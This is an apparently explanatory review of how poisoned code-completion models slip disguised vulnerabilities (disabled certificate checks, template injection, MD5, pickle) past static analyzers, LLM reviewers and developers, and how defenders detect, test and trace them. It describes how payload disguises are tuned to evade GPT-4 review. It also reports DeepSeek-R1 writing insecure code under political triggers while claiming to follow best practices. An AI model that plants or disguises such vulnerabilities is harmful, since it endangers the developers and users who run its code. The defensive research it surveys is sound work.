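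Static analysis and LLM review can complement each other, depending on how a team combines them. In one common arrangement, the analyzer raises alerts and a language model dismisses those it considers false. *ZeroFalse* (2025) tested this on two datasets. On OpenVuln, GPT-5 dismissed 91.4% of the false alarms without dismissing any real vulnerability. On the other dataset, from the security organization OWASP, the smaller gpt-oss-20b dismissed 90% of the false alarms, but its reported scores imply that about one in eight of the alerts it dismissed was a real vulnerability.

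This arrangement saves developers time but cannot find anything the analyzer missed. CodeQL flagged only 8% of the template payloads selected against other analyzers, so even a perfect language model reviewing its alerts could confirm no more than 8%. To catch the rest, the reviewer has to examine code that the analyzer passed, and the team has to reject a completion when either check flags it. In the experiment by Munir and colleagues, such a combination caught more than any of its detectors alone, but combining checks also gives developers the false alarms from each one.

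A team could also let a strict static rule, such as the certificate rule described earlier, choose what the language model reviews. The model would answer a closed question about each setting that the analyzer cannot determine, and the developer would see a warning only if the model confirmed the problem. Most completions would never reach the model, which would save time and avoid many false alarms. For the certificate vulnerability, CodeScan reduced the average cost of scanning a poisoned model from $2.68 to about 2 cents by sending GPT-5 mini only suspicious patterns. But CodeScan selects those patterns by comparing many completions, so the savings from a rule that examines one completion at a time could be quite different.

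Automated review can be more thorough with more time and money. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, automated systems searched open-source software, without human help, for vulnerabilities that the organizers had inserted. Ghanem reports that together the systems found 54 of the 63 (86%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. That might be affordable before an important release, but it is more than a million times the cost of the short GPT-5 mini reviews.

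## Can unusual code or observed behavior reveal a disguised payload?

Disguising a payload means changing or adding code in ways the programming task does not require. For example, an honest developer has little reason to compute `False` in a roundabout way. A defender might therefore treat needless indirection as a warning sign, without working out what it hides. This only helps if disguised payloads look unusual and harmless code rarely does.

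### What a disguise costs the attacker

A stronger reviewer makes the attacker change more code. Yan and colleagues scored how similar each payload was to the original code, with 1 meaning identical. Across the 15 vulnerabilities, payloads that only had to get past static analyzers averaged 0.76, while those that also had to get past GPT-4 averaged 0.46. The GPT-4 versions scored 0.75 for the template example, 0.52 for the disabled certificate check, 0.30 for the use of MD5 (an outdated hash function), and 0.24 for loading data with `pickle`.

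The score is only a rough guide to how suspicious a payload looks, because it compares the payload with a plain version that the defender never sees. Code can differ greatly from that version and still look ordinary. The researchers also tried to keep the changes small by favoring candidates that resembled the original and telling the language model to make its changes as simple as possible. In their separate test of general-purpose code changes, two of 102 versions of the certificate payload got past all five analyzers. Both did so by replacing the literal `False` with a short expression that a developer could easily overlook.

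A heavy disguise is also harder for the poisoned model to reproduce. Among completions containing template payload code, 97.2% worked with the lightest disguise and 84.6% with the heaviest. For the certificate payload, the figures were 96.1% and 88.6%. The failures could alert a defender. Of the 155 broken template completions with the heaviest disguise, 77 used pieces of the payload in unrelated code, where they served no purpose. But a moderately disguised payload can still be reliable. The template payload designed to evade GPT-4 worked in 98.2% of cases.

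An attacker might also choose disguises that resemble everyday code. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) studies rewriting code to protect it from AI agents that search for weaknesses. The agents had much more trouble identifying and undoing rewrites modeled on real repositories than fixed rewrites such as loop unrolling, which writes out a loop's repeated steps. This suggests that a disguise need not look strange, although the study did not involve poisoned completions.

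### How often harmless code looks suspicious

Yan and colleagues collected 20 harmless snippets that use `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and 20 that decode base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. GPT-4 wrongly flagged all 20 `eval` snippets and 13 of the base64 snippets. The samples are small, so at 95% confidence the true false positive rates could be as low as 83% and 41%. These rates apply only to code that uses these techniques, and the rate across all completions would be much lower.

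Yet GPT-4 flagged the disguise in only three of the 30 payloads described earlier, which the researchers had selected to get past it. A reviewer that reacts to certain techniques can therefore regularly flag harmless code and still miss a payload that an attacker has tested against it.

The researchers suggest asking a language model whether code is obfuscated, meaning deliberately hard to understand. They see some potential in this but leave it for future research. One of their concerns is that people also obfuscate code for legitimate reasons, such as protecting their copyright. This is a serious problem when scanning published software but matters less for completions, because there is no good reason for a coding assistant to suggest obfuscated code in an ordinary source file. However, a lightly disguised payload may use only standard language features, and a model could reasonably classify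 it as not obfuscated. It might be more useful to ask whether the task requires code that is so indirect.

An unusual technique is stronger evidence of a payload if harmless code rarely uses it. Suppose one completion in a thousand contains a payload, and every payload uses dynamic evaluation, which runs text as code. If 1% of harmless completions also use it, a rule against it would flag 10 payloads and about 100 harmless completions in every 10,000, so about one alert in 11 would be real. If only 0.1% of harmless completions use it, about half the alerts would be real. The same rule could therefore work well in a small web application that never needs dynamic evaluation but be useless in a program built around plug-ins.

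In *PyFEX*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,961 malicious Python packages and found that 77% ran code dynamically and 56% used encoding, but they warn that flagging all obfuscated code would cause too many false alarms. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that existing tools wrongly flagged between 1,927 and 2,117 harmless packages, partly because these make many of the same calls as malicious ones. The study's own system, which looks for patterns of behavior, wrongly flagged two. However, patterns learned from malicious packages may not help detect vulnerable completions, because a malicious package might steal passwords, whereas a vulnerable completion does its ordinary job without a safeguard.

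### Simplifying code before the scan

A tool can decode encoded strings and scan the results instead of flagging every encoded string. In the certificate example, it would trace the setting back to the expression that produces it, calculate the value, and write that value into a temporary copy of the code. The ordinary rule would then match `verify=False`, while `verify=True` would produce no alert. The developer would still receive the original completion, so an error in the copy could cause a wrong verdict but could not break the program.

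This should work on the published payloads for the running examples, since what they hide does not depend on outside input. The best measurements come from JavaScript, where obfuscation is common. *CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Google uses to recover text hidden by one popular obfuscator. A Gemini model finds the helper functions that the obfuscator adds, and the tool runs those functions in isolation. Ordinary program analysis then puts the recovered text back in its place in the code. In tests on code obfuscated at four preset levels, Gemini was correct on 99.56% of the files for which it gave an answer. The later steps finished without a crash or timeout for 98.93% of files, in an average of 2.3 seconds.

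These figures describe a tool built for a known obfuscator, and a run that finishes without crashing may still produce a wrong result. A payload disguised by a language model follows no fixed template, so the tool would need to handle many kinds of indirection. It would leave a value unresolved if the value came from a settings file or a feature it did not model.

A language model can simplify code more flexibly than conventional tools, but it may change what the code does. In *JsDeObsBench*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) had six models simplify obfuscated JavaScript programs and checked whether the results still passed the programs' tests. Between 30% and 93% passed, depending on the model, with GPT-4o doing best. Two conventional tools reached about 84%. GPT-4o also shortened the code by 38%, counted in operators and operands, compared with 2% and 22% for the conventional tools. Newer models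 would probably do better.

Some errors a model makes when simplifying obfuscated code could hide a vulnerability. When Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an obfuscated program that prints "world hello", the model worked out the correct text in its reasoning but answered with the more familiar "hello world". A model simplifying the certificate payload could similarly replace an unusual insecure setting with the usual secure one. A scanner should therefore examine both the original and the simplified copy, and use conventional analysis to calculate the values wherever possible.

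Python adds its own difficulties because a program can decide at run time which function a name refers to. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that even widely used tools for restructuring code can change the code's behavior without developers noticing. Simplifying code also cannot help if the scanner has no rule for the vulnerability this reveals.

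### Allowing only direct forms of sensitive calls

A project can prohibit disguised settings outright. For example, its coding policy could require every call to `requests` to omit `verify`, set it to the literal `True`, or give the path to an approved certificate file. A scanner enforcing this policy would reject a roundabout expression without calculating its value. This is stricter than the rule described earlier, which accepts any setting that the analyzer can determine is on. Developers could still use an approved certificate file to connect to a test server with a self-signed certificate without turning off certificate verification.

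The scanner still has to recognize that a call goes to `requests`. A payload could import the library indirectly, so the policy would also have to restrict dynamic imports and evaluation. Alternatively, the project could provide one function for all outgoing connections, with no option to disable the check, and forbid direct use of networking libraries elsewhere. Reviewers could then concentrate on that function and the few exempt files.

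Google has applied this principle on a large scale, as two of its papers describe. In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021), Wang, Bangert and Kern describe a company-wide policy that replaces risky browser functions with secure ones to prevent cross-site scripting, the same kind of attack as in the template example. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports that secure-by-design practices have brought some common classes of defects close to zero across hundreds of applications. These are the company's own accounts and concern defects in general rather than planted payloads, but they show that thousands of developers can work under such restrictions.

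A ban on a code pattern causes more disruption when legitimate code uses that pattern often. The direct Jinja2 call is so rare that banning it would inconvenience almost nobody, but about one in ten of the GitHub files that call `requests.get` disable the certificate check. Existing projects could have many violations to fix. *Secure Coding Practices in Java* (2017) cites a study by Egele and colleagues in which 88% of 11,748 Android applications broke at least one of six rules for using cryptography.

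Long lists of permitted or forbidden calls are also hard to maintain. *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* (2023) reports that SharpLab, a website that runs C# code, abandoned such a list because it needed constant upkeep. A short policy for a few sensitive calls is easier to manage, but attackers can still use calls it doesn't mention. It also doesn't detect a missing authorization check in code that uses only approved functions.

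### Comparing completions from different models

A developer can also check whether a task needs indirection by giving the same prompt to an independently trained model. If the second model writes an ordinary `requests.get` call and the first builds its arguments in several unexplained steps, the developer has a reason to look more closely. Two correct completions often differ in names, structure and choice of library, so comparing their text would raise constant false alarms. A useful comparison would focus on security-relevant facts, such as whether each completion checks the certificate.

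Determining those facts runs into the same problem as static analysis. If the tool can determine that the first completion disables the check, it can raise an alert without a second model. Comparing completions helps more when the tool cannot determine the setting, because a simple alternative shows that the complexity was unnecessary. The comparison could also reveal omissions. If only the second completion checks that an invoice belongs to the logged-in user, the tool could flag the difference without a general rule about invoices.

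A second completion from the same model is a poor substitute. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, the 178 completions that contained the lightly disguised template payload after one pass of training came from at most 25 of the 40 prompts, or an average of at least 7.12 out of ten completions per affected prompt. If a defender compares one of these payloads with another completion for the same prompt, the chance that both contain the payload is at least

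$$\frac{178/25-1}{9}\approx 0.68.$$

If the trigger is a comment, removing comments before asking the model again could help. The template payload almost disappeared without the trigger, but the payload that makes a server listen on every interface still appeared in 129 of 400 completions, down only from 176. If the trigger is an import that the program needs, the defender cannot remove it without changing the task.

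An independent model avoids some of these problems, but it may have been trained on the same poisoned files, and even an unpoisoned model may suggest insecure code. If it disabled certificate checks as often as the GitHub files do, its completion would match the payload about one time in ten. Both models could also make the same mistake without poisoning being the cause, such as leaving out the ownership check. Because a second completion adds cost and delay, a team might request one only for code that handles passwords, network connections or other sensitive operations.

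### Running the code

A security test can detect a vulnerability regardless of how the code looks. In the certificate example, a defender makes the completed function connect to a test server whose certificate no trusted authority has signed. A secure function refuses the connection, while a vulnerable one returns the page, however well the setting is disguised. The test should run in an environment isolated from other systems and without real passwords, since the code may do more than expected. Because the test needs a complete function and its libraries, it is usually better to run it at the commit than in the editor.

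Unit tests often replace the network with a prepared response, so they never check a certificate. They can still help if the replacement records how the program called it. Any payload that works by passing `verify=False` to `requests` must produce that value by the time of the call, so the replacement can record it. A replacement that records only calls to `requests` would miss a connection made through another library, but the test server would catch it.

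*Secure Coding Practices in Java* describes earlier studies that intercepted connections in this way and found vulnerable Android applications and software libraries. Similar tests would work for the other running examples. A test can submit a username containing HTML characters and check that the page displays them as text, or start the server and check which address it listens on. Exploit tests can also find vulnerabilities that scanners miss, as they did in the BaxBench experiment described earlier.

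A test shows only the behavior that occurs while it runs. If a payload disables certificate checks only for outside addresses, a test against a local server will pass. Malicious packages use conditions like this to avoid detection. Wang, Fan and colleagues report that 59% of the malicious packages in their test set either checked their environment before acting or hid their harmful code where ordinary analysis would not start it. A conventional system that ran the packages and had GPT-5 judge the recorded behavior caught 45.2% of the malicious ones. Its precision was 50%, which is no better than guessing on a set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages.

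Their own tool, PyFEX, explores both sides of each condition. It supplies artificial objects when something is missing and calls functions that the program has not used. Calling those functions alone increased the number of executed statements by 47%. In the certificate example, PyFEX could follow the branches for local and outside addresses and record both connections. A detector based on PyFEX caught 99.9% of the malicious packages with 99.1% precision. The comparison may have favored PyFEX because the researchers corrected labeling errors they found by examining its apparent failures, although the dataset's maintainers confirmed the errors.

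Finding a vulnerable completion also requires knowing which behavior is wrong. An attempt to steal passwords is suspicious in almost any program, but a page that displays an invoice may be working as intended. A tester has to log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice to find a missing ownership check, and request the same refund twice to find the refund flaw described earlier. Neither flaw needs a disguise, and running every line of the code will not reveal either one unless someone has specified what the program should refuse to do.

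## Do developers notice what the scanners let through?

A developer who reads a completion before accepting it could catch a payload that the scanners missed. In two small laboratory studies of poisoned assistants, developers rarely caught the payloads. Warnings can help, but in one experiment about a third of the warned developers accepted the insecure code anyway.

### Ten developers and two disguised payloads

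To see whether people would accept their disguised payloads, Yan and colleagues recruited ten programmers with an average of 5.7 years of experience. Six had a security background, and the other four were software developers who had taken cybersecurity courses. All had used AI coding assistants.

All participants did the same two tasks, using plain English to describe the code they wanted. In the first, they had to fetch a list of product categories from another website and display it on a web page. A poisoned model supplied code containing both the template payload and the disabled certificate check. In the second, they built a simple chat server with help from a clean model. They could search the web but not consult other language models, and they did not know that one model was poisoned.

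Nine of the ten developers accepted at least one payload, copying the code without examining it closely. The tenth, who was generally dissatisfied with how well AI-written code works, edited the suggestion slightly, but the edited code still contained a payload. With only ten developers, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The paper's statistical test uses a different count for the poisoned model, eight acceptances out of ten, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The count for the clean model is seven out of ten. The test found no significant difference, but it had too few participants to show that developers cannot tell poisoned code from clean code. With seven acceptances of clean code, acceptances of poisoned code would have had to fall to two for the result to be significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference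 runs from 28 percentage points fewer acceptances for the poisoned code to 48 points more. The test also treats the results as coming from 20 separate people, although each participant appears twice.

Every participant used the poisoned model first, on the web page, and the clean model second, on the chat server, so even a larger sample could not have separated the effect of the model from the effects of task and order. If developers are more suspicious of networking code, or get careless toward the end of a session, that could hide a real effect of the model or produce a false one. The study also had no group that saw the plain payloads, so it can't show whether disguising the payloads made developers more or less likely to accept them.

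### Plain payloads and three kinds of help

Developers also miss vulnerabilities written in their usual form. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) begins with a survey of 238 people. Nearly 90% were students, though most had also worked as paid programmers. About half said they always or often trusted tools that complete code as they type, compared with 12% for tools that generate code from a description. Their reasons mostly concerned whether the code worked, and only three people mentioned security as a reason for distrust. When the researchers showed them two insecure snippets, 8.4% found the vulnerable lines in both.

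The researchers then brought 30 professional developers from three companies into the lab. The developers averaged ten years of experience, and 12 worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten used a completion tool that suggested the next piece of code, such as a function's arguments. Another ten used a generation tool that wrote a whole snippet from a description. The last ten had no AI tool but could search the web. Both tools ran on a 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen model, which the developers did not know was poisoned.

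The first task was to encrypt social security numbers, and the poisoned model suggested using ECB mode and a hard-coded key. The second was to search a database, and the model suggested code open to SQL injection. The third was to look up a website's network address, and the model suggested code that let an attacker add their own commands. The table shows how many of the ten developers in each group wrote vulnerable code, with the number who used the planted suggestion in brackets. One developer without a tool did not complete the encryption task.

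| Weakness | Completion tool | Generation tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 8 (4) | 10 (9) | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 3 (3) | 8 (8) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 8 (3) | 9 (9) | 9 |
| Command injection | 5 (3) | 7 (7) | 2 |

The paper's significance tests treat these results as independent, although each developer contributed several. Counting developers instead of results still shows a clear difference. Seven of the ten who used the generation tool accepted all four planted weaknesses, and nobody with the completion tool did. But the poisoned tool did not make every task worse, since nine of the ten developers without an AI tool wrote a query open to SQL injection.

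Most users of the completion tool started with a web search, so its lower numbers don't mean that they recognized the payloads. When they pasted in a complete example, the tool made no suggestion, and when they typed one out, they ignored the suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write. One developer had chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB, which is insecure, while fixing an unrelated error. Current completion tools often write whole functions, so their influence on developers may be closer to that of the generation tool.

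Users of the generation tool usually entered a short request, skimmed the answer and checked that the program produced the right output. One of the few exceptions was a user who repeatedly asked the tool for safer code, fixed the SQL injection and added a filter to the address lookup. The researchers counted that lookup as secure, although the filter printed in the paper rejects only two of the characters that the command shell interprets and allows others.

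Security specialists did no better overall. With the completion tool, three of the four specialists accepted ECB, while none of the six other developers did. These groups are tiny, and some of the specialists knew little about cryptography. One said he was too rushed to think about security. Developers may take more care with code for their own products than with a lab exercise, although real deadlines could have the opposite effect.

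### What developers check

An experiment with an ordinary assistant suggests that poisoning is not the main reason people overlook insecure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. Unlike Yan and colleagues, they could separate the assistant's effect from the task's, because they varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot. One task was to open an encrypted connection, where a common mistake is to accept any certificate, as in the running example.

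Copilot helped the developers write working code, but it did not significantly improve security. The researchers had told all the participants that they would evaluate security, but only two mentioned it in their requests to Copilot. Many participants did not realize that their finished code was insecure.

Editors that suggest changes across a file or project make it even easier to accept code without reading it, because the developer accepts each edit by pressing Tab. Lyu and colleagues surveyed 269 users of AI-integrated editors, most of them professional developers. Only 28.6% said they always review such suggestions thoroughly, while 32.0% skim them or rarely look closely. Most (57.2%) focus on whether the logic works, and 12.3% explicitly check security. A clean appearance is a reason to accept a suggestion for 55.0% of respondents, and 37.9% skip the review when the alternative is typing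 something long themselves.

Most respondents (81.1%) had noticed insecure suggestions, so these habits do not come from a belief that the suggestions are safe. The figures are self-reported, and many respondents worked for one large company, so habits elsewhere could differ.

An editor can also steer attention away from a vulnerability. After a developer accepts an edit, the editor may move the cursor to the next suggested change, and the developer may never see the code in between. Lyu and colleagues tested this with files that contained the same flaw in several places. After the first repair, the open model behind the Zed editor skipped other instances of the flaw in 90% of trials. The average for four commercial editors was 52.5%. The paper also reports that insecure edits were accepted 69% of the time after a run of good ones, but the researchers simulated those sessions, so the figure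 reflects how often the model suggested something insecure rather than how often people accept it.

A coding agent delivers a finished set of changes, often spread over many files, so nobody reads the code as the agent writes it. People probably read a smaller share of that code, but these surveys and experiments didn't measure this. Lyu and colleagues caution that the effects of accepting edits with a single key may not apply to agents. GitHub requires a person to review and approve an agent's pull request, but that person can approve it without reading every line.

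### Whether developers heed a warning

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, a manipulated assistant suggested the outdated hash function MD5. Security prompts, warnings about the assistant's suggestions and official guidelines all made developers more aware of security. But 32% of those warned that the assistant's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak implementation, believing, often confidently, that it was secure.

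This suggests that a warning has to explain the problem it reports. A developer who thinks MD5 is adequate may take a general warning for a false alarm. The warning would be harder to dismiss if it named a suitable replacement and explained that attackers can test guesses against MD5 very quickly. For a disguised payload, the warning should also state what the code does when it runs, because a developer who sees no `verify=False` may conclude that the scanner is wrong.

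*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) found 69 real conversations in which ChatGPT raised security without being asked. Most of its remarks were general, such as a reminder to keep privacy in mind. Of the 69, 14 led to further questions about security. In one case ChatGPT recommended prepared statements, which keep a database query separate from the user's input, and the developer asked for a version that used them. These conversations offer only a little evidence on how to word such remarks, because the study did not test whether specific ones work better than general ones.

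Developers can also get security advice before they write code. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 80 freelancers to build a registration feature and told some of them to store passwords securely. This instruction significantly improved security, including among developers who were also told to use an AI assistant. It probably helped partly because developers could pass the requirement on to the assistant. This may not work with a poisoned model, which could produce its payload even when asked for secure code.

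A warning next to a completion reaches the developer while the code is still easy to reject. By the time of the commit, the code works and other code may depend on it, so the developer has more reason to dispute the warning. But a developer who is busy fixing an error, like the one who accepted ECB, may pay little attention to a warning in the editor. None of these experiments tested the same warning at different moments, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

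People also respond less to a warning they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Lyu and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues, who found that people habituate less to security warnings whose appearance varies. But varying the design can't help much if the warnings are usually wrong. With the hypothetical detector from earlier, where one alert in 57 is correct, a developer who receives 100 completions a day would see about five false alarms a day and one correct alert every 11 days. Most developers would encounter payloads far less often than that, and might never see a correct alert about one.

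A scanner that finds less can therefore protect more. If developers heed a share $h$ of its correct alerts, the share of payloads stopped is

$$\text{recall}\times h.$$

If developers heed half the alerts from a noisy scanner with 90% recall, it stops 45% of payloads. A quieter scanner with only 60% recall stops more, 54%, if they heed 90% of its alerts. These values are hypothetical, because the studies described here did not measure how $h$, the fraction of alerts developers heed, changes as false alarms become more common. A team could estimate $h$ by planting harmless test vulnerabilities in suggestions and recording what fraction its developers reject after a warning.

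### Blocking a completion

Blocking takes the decision away from the developer, so a misplaced belief that the code is secure no longer matters. It also stops legitimate code whenever the scanner is wrong. Let $p$ be the share of alerts that are correct, $L$ the average harm from an accepted payload, and $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless completion. If an unnecessary warning costs nothing, blocking is better than warning when

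$$p(1-h)L>(1-p)c.$$

In the password experiment, 68% of the notified developers did not accept a weak suggestion. With $h$ at 68% and one alert in 57 correct, blocking is worthwhile only if a payload does more than 175 times as much harm as an unnecessary block. If half the alerts are correct, the payload needs to do only a little over three times as much harm. In daily use, $h$ would probably be lower than in an experiment with a single task, which strengthens the case for blocking.

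A team can therefore decide for each rule whether to block the code or only warn about it. For example, it could block the direct Jinja2 call, which legitimate code rarely uses, but only warn about a server that listens on every interface and ask the developer whether outside computers should be able to connect.

Developers can get around a block by typing the code themselves or turning off the scanner, and they are more likely to do so if it often blocks code they need. A team could allow exceptions but require a colleague to approve each one. If the developer can dismiss the block with one click, it is as easy to ignore as a warning. Blocking also doesn't stop a payload that the scanner fails to flag. The developer then sees no message and may assume the code is safe.

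## Does an alert show that the model was poisoned, and can the source be found?

An alert is evidence that a completion is unsafe, but only weak evidence that the model was poisoned, because unpoisoned models also write vulnerable code. A developer can reject the code without knowing the cause. The cause matters more to whoever decides whether to keep using the model, because a poisoned model will produce the planted vulnerability again whenever the trigger appears.

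### How often unpoisoned models write vulnerable code

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 119 programming tasks that involve a security-relevant operation but never mention security. They ran each program through ordinary tests and an attack test. Among the newest flagship models, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of single completions passed the ordinary tests but failed the attack test.

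Other studies report higher rates. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven somewhat older models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 48.4% to 62.4% of the outputs. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) had five models complete ten partly written programs in four languages. Depending on the model, at least one weakness appeared in 40% to 59% of the Go samples, 52% to 81% of the Python samples (63% for GPT-5) and 83% to 90% of the JavaScript samples.

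Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues counted every weakness their analysis found, including placeholder passwords in database connections, whereas an attack test looks for one particular flaw. These tasks were also chosen because security matters in them, so the rate across everyday completions is probably lower. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that even when frontier models were asked for secure code and given the static analysis guidelines, more than 13% of outputs were still vulnerable.

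The normal rate also depends on the weakness and the model. Nearly every model tested by Santos de Moura and colleagues wrote user input to a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Finding that flaw in a completion is therefore almost no evidence of poisoning. Cross-site scripting, the weakness in the template example, would be more surprising from some models than from others. Its rate fell to zero in OpenAI's flagship models but stayed at the maximum in Qwen's models.

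Even a sudden increase in alerts after a model update can happen without poisoning. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were worse than earlier ones at avoiding one kind of resource exhaustion. The earlier models had solved the task with a plain text search, but the newer ones treated the user's search text as a regular expression, which an attacker can write so that the search takes extremely long. Someone who looked at only one of these models might have suspected tampering.

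### What a single alert is worth

Let $\pi$ be the share of completions that carry a planted payload, $r$ the share of those that the scanner flags, and $f$ the share of all other completions that it flags. The share of alerts that concern planted code is

$$P(\text{planted}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose one completion in 10,000 carries a planted payload, and the scanner always flags it but also flags 5% of the other completions. In 10,000 completions, the scanner would flag the payload and about 500 others, so only about 0.2% of alerts would concern planted code.

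Some of those 500 alerts would be false, and some would correctly report accidental vulnerabilities. A better scanner can remove only the false ones. If 2% of the other completions were vulnerable by accident, a perfect scanner would still raise about 200 alerts for them, and planted code would account for only 0.5% of all alerts.

An alert is stronger evidence of poisoning if the rule behind it rarely fires on ordinary code. Yan and colleagues drew their clean training files from a pool of about 432,000, of which 536 were relevant to the template example and only ten contained the direct Jinja2 call. If the attacker had chosen that vulnerability, and the rule against the call fired on one in 10,000 of the other completions, half of the rule's alerts would be for planted code. A disabled certificate check is much weaker evidence because honest programmers often disable the check. An attempt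 to disguise the disabled check is a better sign of intent than the vulnerability itself.

### Sampling with and without the trigger

A poisoned model should write the payload more often when the trigger is present. A defender who suspects that a particular comment is the trigger can therefore request many completions with and without it, and compare how often the payload appears.

Comparing completions with and without the trigger works well in one experiment by Yan and colleagues and badly in another. After one pass of training with the SIMPLE attack and a comment as the trigger, 154 of 400 completions were insecure with the comment and 3 of 400 without it, a difference of about 51 times. When the trigger was an unrelated import statement, the counts were 149 and 78, a difference of less than two times.

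The value of such a comparison depends on how much more probable the result is under one explanation than under the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{clean})}.$$

Suppose a defender draws 20 completions with the suspected comment and 20 without it, and the insecure call appears in 8 of the first group and none of the second. This result is about 600 times as likely at the rates measured for SIMPLE as it is for a clean model that writes the call 20% of the time with or without the comment. It raises the probability of poisoning from the 0.2% in the example above to about 55%.

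For the import trigger, a typical result would be 7 insecure completions in the first group and 4 in the second. This result is only 1.7 times as likely at the measured rates as it is for a clean model with a constant rate of 27.5%, so the probability of poisoning rises only from 0.2% to 0.35%. The defender would need about 100 completions of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

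These calculations treat completions as independent, but completions for the same code prompt tend to resemble each other, so using several prompts is better. They also compare only two explanations, although a clean model's error rate can also change sharply with context. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that code for verifying signed login tokens was insecure in 73% of working Go samples but only 4% of working Python samples, because the Python library won't decode a token unless the programmer names the signing algorithm.

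Yan and colleagues suggest that a model has more trouble distinguishing a code trigger because it resembles the ordinary code the model learned from. The payload then also appears in completions for prompts without the trigger. In the import experiment, 19.5% of completions without the trigger were insecure. That rate is within the range that Santos de Moura and colleagues measured for the newest unpoisoned flagship models, though on different tasks, so the poisoned model could be mistaken for an unpoisoned one that sometimes writes insecure code. Two more passes through the training data made the contrast clearer, with 161 insecure completions when the import was present and 20 when it was absent, but a defender can't control how long someone else trained the model.

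### Which context to vary

The defender in these examples already suspects the right comment or import. Without an alert, a defender usually has no reason to suspect one phrase more than any other. An alert makes the search easier because the trigger is probably somewhere in the code prompt that produced the payload. A defender could remove one line at a time and see when the payload disappears. For a 30-line prompt, generating 20 completions per version would take 600 completions, which is a manageable number.

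That search can still fail because the trigger may be a formatting style or a kind of programming task, which no single line contains. The developer may also not know everything the editor added to the prompt.

Testing many contexts also makes some look like triggers by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, 30 comparisons on a clean model would yield one or two apparent triggers on average. CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, described earlier, compared 121 contexts. If the true rate of insecure code had been 19% in all of them, any given context would have reached the reported 68 insecure responses out of 250 about once in a thousand tries, but at least one of the 121 would have done so about 11% of the time. This rough calculation assumes that all the tasks were equally hard and that both reported rates measure the same thing. It is a reason to repeat the test on new tasks with only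 the suspected phrase, though it doesn't refute the finding.

CrowdStrike also published two responses to a request for code that handles PayPal transactions. The code for the ordinary request was secure. When the request mentioned a financial institution based in Tibet, the model produced invalid PHP that hard-coded secret values and extracted user data insecurely, along with a claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices. A single pair is weak evidence, because two answers to an identical prompt can also differ this much.

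Even a real and repeatable contrast would not prove that anyone planted it. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the model refused 45% of coding requests related to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, even though its reasoning contained plans for valid answers. This fits CrowdStrike's suggestion that the insecure code is a side effect of political training. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, connects the case with emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave in one narrow way changes its behavior elsewhere.

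### Tracing a completion to its training files

Whoever holds the training data can look for the files that the model learned to produce the payload from. Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer for a provider that has fine-tuned a model and receives a report of a malicious completion. The provider needs the report and the training files, but no record of how each file changed the model during training.

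First, a language model (GPT-4.1 in the main tests) reads the code prompt and the completion and writes a "fingerprint", Gao and colleagues' term for a structured description of the unsafe behavior. The fingerprint includes the type of vulnerability, a plain-language explanation of why it is dangerous, its usual form, other ways of writing it, and the insecure snippet.

The second step narrows the search. Another model, UniXcoder, converts the snippet into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar code. CodeTracer divides every training file into functions and converts those too. The score of a file $d$ with functions $d_1,\dots,d_n$ is

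$$H(c,d)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\operatorname{sim}\big(v(c),v(d_i)\big),$$

where $c$ is the snippet, $v$ gives the vector and $\operatorname{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Because only the best-matching function counts, a short payload in a long file can still produce a high score. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.

Finally, GPT-4.1 compares the fingerprint with each of these files to check whether the file shows the same unsafe behavior. The provider can then remove the files that GPT-4.1 identifies and fine-tune again from a clean pre-trained model, since removing files doesn't change a model that has already learned from them.

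The main tests covered eight attacks and the three running examples, with 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. The attacks succeeded on 17% to 89% of the targeted prompts before tracing, and on at most 3% after the traced files were removed. Tracing one reported completion cost $0.33 and took 47 seconds. CodeTracer still missed at most 2% of the poisoned template files when Gao and colleagues increased the clean data to 8 million files.

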